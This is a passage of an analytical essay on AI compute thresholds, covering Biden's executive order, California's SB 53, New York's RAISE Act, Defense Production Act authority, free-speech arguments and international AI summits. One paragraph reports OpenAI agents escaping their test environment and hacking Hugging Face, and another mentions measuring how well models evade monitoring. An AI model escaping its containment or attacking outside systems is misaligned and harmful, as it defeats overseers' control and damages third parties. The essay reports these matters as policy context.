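This is only an illustration, because Ho and colleagues found that the annual gain could be anywhere from nothing to fiftyfold, mainly because *k* differed so much between the three Llama families. At fiftyfold, the requirement would fall in three years to what one H100 can do in a few weeks. That range is too wide for officials to derive a precise threshold from it. Ho and colleagues also lacked the data to test whether progress is faster at large scales than at small ones.

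The sum does show a problem with the updating clause. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise the threshold, so that it keeps applying only to rich companies, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, so that it keeps applying to the same capabilities. A threshold of 4.6×10<sup>23</sup> would have burdened the small developers that commenters wanted to protect. Even monthly updates by Commerce would not have satisfied both groups of critics.

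### The models of 2026

The researchers' fear proved more accurate than the commenters'. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that these included models that set new performance records. If the order had still been in force with its original threshold, Anthropic could have released some of the most capable models in the world without crossing it.

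On LessWrong, a forum where people often debate AI risk, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figure includes the training after the initial stage, so leaving out that training can't explain why the figure is low. But Anthropic said "most", not "all", and another participant, Vladimir Nesov, thought this left room for its largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. He guessed that reproducing the first version of Fable 5 would take about 10<sup>26</sup> operations even with the improved methods of 2026. If he is right, the threshold would still have caught the strongest models and missed those just behind them.

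Some researchers now propose to measure the model itself instead of the compute used to train it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit, because it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. In examples of his reported by Radar Digital, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement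 learning, which carries its own risks. Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model with evidence of how well it can evade monitoring and how much it contributes to developing its successors.

### Where the figure survives

California adopted the same threshold in state law after the order ended. SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If Kaplan's figure is right, most of the Claude models of 2026 fall outside that definition. The law does require a state department to review the definitions every year from 2027.

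SB 53 also has a revenue test, which Biden's order lacked. Any company that trains a frontier model must publish certain information about it and report serious safety incidents. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heavier duties, which include publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

New York's legislature used the same figure in the RAISE Act of 2025, at first alongside a minimum training cost of $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's law and adopted its revenue test. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a law on frontier models.

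Exceeding a compute threshold doesn't ensure that the public hears about a problem. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that after OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. SB 53 defines reportable incidents largely by the harm they cause or threaten, rather than by the size of the model.

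The argument in Washington is now about a lower threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported in October that a draft bill written by Anthropic set it at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. David Sacks, the investor who had helped to weaken Trump's June order, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He later said the threshold was a hundredth of the compute used by the leading models, which he put at about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Most of Anthropic's recent models used less than a tenth of his figure, or less than ten times the threshold. But Sacks has a point about start-ups. At the prices in the table, 10<sup>25</sup> operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded young company can afford, and the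 price is falling.

Small developers in California may lose some of their protection too. In November 2026 the Governor of California announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, and for independent testing during training, development and deployment (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature would have to decide whether a company with ten employees should meet the same standards as OpenAI.

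## Legal authority at home and agreement abroad

California's legislature can write a threshold into law, but Biden was using an executive order, which can't impose duties on private companies unless the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president that power. One commenter wrote, "In my civics class, I learned that Congress passes laws, not the President."

Most of the order needed no special power because it told federal agencies what to do. Another commenter explained that an executive order directs the executive branch and outsiders generally face no penalty for violating the order itself. Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, accepted that the president could tell agencies to gather information and manage their own use of AI. He counted 136 tasks in the order, including 17 reports, 32 guidance documents and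 11 proposed regulations. His main legal objection was to section 4.2, which created duties for companies.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, soon after the Korean War began. It has reauthorized the Act 53 times, according to *The AI Executive Order*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Title I of the Act lets the president make companies accept contracts and fill defence orders before their other orders. The president can also allocate scarce materials. The government used these powers to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Title III lets the government spend money to expand production needed for defence.

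Under section 705 in Title VII of the Defense Production Act, the president can require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony to administer the Act, and can use this power to study whether American industry can support the national defence. Wilfully refusing to comply is a crime.

Biden's order cited the Defense Production Act only as a whole, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, identifies Title VII as the part Biden used. Title VII allowed Commerce to ask companies questions, but not to take over a model or decide what a company should produce.

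Biden invoked a separate law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for the rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies. He also relied on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015.

### Production, safety and the power of Congress

One commenter called the use of the Act a leap that was "unlikely to survive a legal challenge". Another wrote that every other use had been to keep production of something in the United States. They thought the government might even be able to demand a copy of a model, but did not see how the Act could justify safety requirements. A third objected that the White House was regulating commerce "by executive fiat", when that power belongs to Congress.

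On the other side, a commenter found the Act "pretty broad and pretty directly relevant". The comment quoted a summary of the president's power to control the civilian economy so that scarce materials are available for defence, and suggested that graphics chips would count as scarce even if models did not. But Biden wasn't using that power, since section 4.2 did not ration anything. The Act's definition of "national defense" supports the order better. Morrison Foerster pointed out that it includes homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, so it plausibly covers a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

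Chilson gave the critics' case in more detail. He argued that officials had mostly used section 705 to find shortages in industrial capacity on which they could spend Title III money. Section 4.2 had no such purpose, he said, and its paperwork might even discourage production. He also said that the president could not bypass Congress, which had 78 AI bills before it, and that the Act was meant for emergencies, but he saw none in an industry that the United States already led.

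The last argument is the weakest, because section 705 does not require the president to declare an emergency, and the government regularly uses the Act for ordinary defence purchases. The argument about production is better. Whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen has little bearing on whether American industry can supply the armed forces. But officials can hardly judge what the industry could supply without asking what it is building, so the questions about training plans, computing clusters and the security of model weights fit section 705 fairly well. A court might have upheld those questions and rejected the ones about safety tests.

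It was also unclear whether companies had to run any tests. Chilson quoted a letter from 20 state attorneys general who thought they did. Hammond (2023), in *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond*, read section 4.2 the same way but supported it. The order requests the results of testing "based on guidance developed by NIST" but does not directly require companies to test. A duty to test would have been harder for the government to defend as a request for information. Hammond called this use of the Act potentially "controversial, but warranted" where models posed real risks to national security. Such risks are a good reason for Congress to give a president this power, but they don't show that it had done so.

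A commenter asked what legal test would decide whether a model posed "a serious risk". Another expected companies to assume that their models did not and leave the government to prove otherwise. The interim compute thresholds mostly avoided this problem, because a company can count operations. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted that the thresholds applied to any large model, while the reports concerned only dual-use foundation models. It thought the administration probably regarded every model above the threshold as dual-use.

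### Free speech and the release of Llama 3

Some commenters thought the First Amendment would protect developers whatever the Act allowed. One wrote that "code is free speech" and credited the principle to a case between AT&T and BSD. That case was about copyright and trade secrets in the Unix operating system.

Another commenter quoted an account of the right case, *Bernstein v. United States*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, but American export rules treated such programs as munitions and required a licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled for him, two to one. The majority held that source code was protected speech and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, because it let the government stop speech before publication. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but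 the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide it again. A different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

Model weights may not have the same protection. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Rozenshtein considers it unsettled whether training a model is a form of expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic selection of content is protected, but several justices questioned how far this protection extends.

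One commenter argued that it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the government to require safety tests before a model's release, and cited the Pentagon Papers case. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused to block publication because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint, but it did not rule out all prior restraints. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. A government trying to block a model that gave real help with weapons could cite that decision.

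Biden's order did not require passing a test before release, so the argument did not apply to it. The confusion on this point is clearest in the question about Meta and Llama 3. The passage that opens with "Yes." follows that question in the surviving copy, perhaps as a reply, and describes blocking such a release as the order's goal.

The order did not let officials reject an AI system, but the White House's fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), had promised that notice and test results would "ensure" safe systems. Information alone can't ensure that, so anyone who believed the promise had to assume that officials could also reject a system. A White House spokesperson added to the confusion by telling *MIT Technology Review* that the mandate would "apply to all future commercial AI models in the US".

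Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024. The largest Llama 3 model followed in July and took about 3.8×10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. That was less than 40% of the general threshold, so the model did not meet the interim condition for reporting.

### Hearings, a proposed rule and revocation

Hammond and Chilson testified before a House subcommittee that oversees technology, Hammond in December 2023 and Chilson in March 2024. Hammond asked Congress to keep the reporting rules for cloud companies from becoming cumbersome or spreading to other purposes. Congress never passed a law confirming or removing the president's power under section 4.2.

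In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent reporting rule. Its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), described the purpose as assessing "defense-relevant capabilities at the frontier of AI research and development". That is closer to the usual purpose of section 705 than the fact sheet's promise of safe products. The proposal relied mainly on the order and the Act for its legal authority, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Commerce had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order. The AI rule that the department abandoned in May 2025 was a separate one on exports.

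One commenter expected the courts to overturn the order "at the first challenge", but no ruling on section 4.2 has turned up. Few companies had much reason to sue. A challenger normally has to show that a rule harms it, but the order affected hardly anyone, and many leading developers had already agreed to disclose safety information voluntarily. The order's revocation then left little to sue over, and the legal question remains open.

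A commenter in the later thread wrote that legislation would be better in theory, but that Congress "couldn't produce a better bill than a wet speak and spell", referring to a talking toy from the 1970s. Because Biden issued the order without Congress, Trump could revoke it on his first day back in office.

Chilson had also warned that section 4.2 would create "a legal precedent for unilateral Presidential regulation of the economy". In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably meant Title I, a much stronger power than the one Biden had used. He thought Biden's use of the Act made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all, but did not settle whether the government could make the company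 drop its conditions or retrain its model.

Rozenshtein also mentioned the major questions doctrine, under which courts are sceptical when officials claim vast powers from ambiguous wording. A questionnaire for at most 15 companies would have been less vulnerable to that doctrine than an order to retrain a model. Chilson's worry about precedent was reasonable, but Title I had been in the Act from the start, so Hegseth could have found it without Biden's example.

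### What the countries agreed at Bletchley

Some commenters thought that even a lawful order would be useless if it applied only to Americans. One predicted that AI companies would move their research abroad, as some encryption software developers had worked from Canada in the 1990s. Another wrote that "no other country is going to comply with these regulations" and that foreign governments would use them to help their own companies catch up. A third imagined someone outside the United States announcing the world's most powerful AI the next day. A commenter also pointed out that watermarking the output of American companies would do nothing about fraud from elsewhere.

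Britain called the summit partly because of this problem. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), the participants agreed that many risks from AI are international and that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and said that developers of unusually powerful models had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

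China signed, as did the United States, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. Russia was not among the signatories. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

The countries promised to develop "respective risk-based policies", and accepted that these might differ according to national circumstances and laws. This made the declaration easy to sign, since no government had to change a law. It sets no limit on any model, provides for no inspections or penalties, and does not mention open-weight models, training compute or military use. It has no deadlines, though the countries looked forward to meeting again in 2024. Meyer (2023) nevertheless called it a promising start, because few people had considered AI a serious threat before that year.

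On the second day, ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, met in a smaller group to discuss testing, according to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Mistral also took part, a day before its co-founder Arthur Mensch signed the open letter against Biden's order. Neither the Chinese government nor any Chinese company did. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders tested models developed in their countries, before and after release, and planned to share the results where safe. Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* described the deal as legally non-binding.

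The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) overstated this agreement, much as the White House fact sheet had overstated the order. It states that the participants "agreed to state-led testing" of new models before release, but in the agreement itself they "recognised the importance" of working together on tests.

According to the same summary, some participants wanted to go much further. They suggested that governments might sometimes presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, with "gates" to pass before release. The commenter who worried about Llama 3 had read something similar into Biden's order. The participants left the idea for later summits in South Korea and France.

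### Reactions to the institutes

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and the institute's first task was to prepare to test the models due in 2024. The American institute was part of NIST.

The record of what Hacker News users thought of all this is thin. No comment in either surviving thread discusses what the declaration contains.

In the second thread, item 38103638, some commenters questioned whether national rules can work. One thought that American regulation would not slow research in other countries. Another accepted that AI carried special risks but challenged supporters to show that federal rules would reduce them, and to address "the thorny issue of proliferation". These are reasonable doubts about controls on models, but they are weaker objections to an institute that tests models. If dangerous models will spread whatever the US government does, officials have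 more reason to find out what those models can do.

Another commenter thought regulators were "jumping the gun", arguing that an AI agent had less ability to act for itself than a jellyfish. That may have been a fair view of the agents of 2023, but a government that wants to wait until agents are more capable before regulating them still needs someone to measure their capabilities.

### The later summits and the White House accord

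The prediction that no other country would accept rules like Biden's was already doubtful when it was made. Since August 2023, China had required security assessments for many generative AI services offered to its public, which went further than a duty to report. The EU's AI Act has placed binding duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold.

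These governments did not copy or enforce the American order, and the commenters were right that it could not bind a developer in Beijing. But its reporting duty was too light to give foreign rivals much of an advantage, and a company was unlikely to move abroad to avoid a few hundred hours of paperwork. The order also had some reach overseas through planned reports on foreigners who trained large models on American cloud services.

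International agreement did not become stronger after Bletchley. None of the next three summits kept the word "safety" in its name. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. These limits were a voluntary version of the "gates" suggested at Bletchley, and each company set its own. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. At the New Delhi summit a year later, both the United States and China endorsed a declaration, again without binding commitments.

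The institutes achieved more than the declarations. In August 2024 the American institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before release. That autumn, it and its British counterpart jointly tested a model from each company. Both institutes continued under new names after the change of government in Washington. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

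The US government's latest attempt to oversee AI developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. Because the commitments are voluntary, the government did not need the Defense Production Act to obtain them, and the accord puts no duty on companies that did not sign it, in the United States or abroad.
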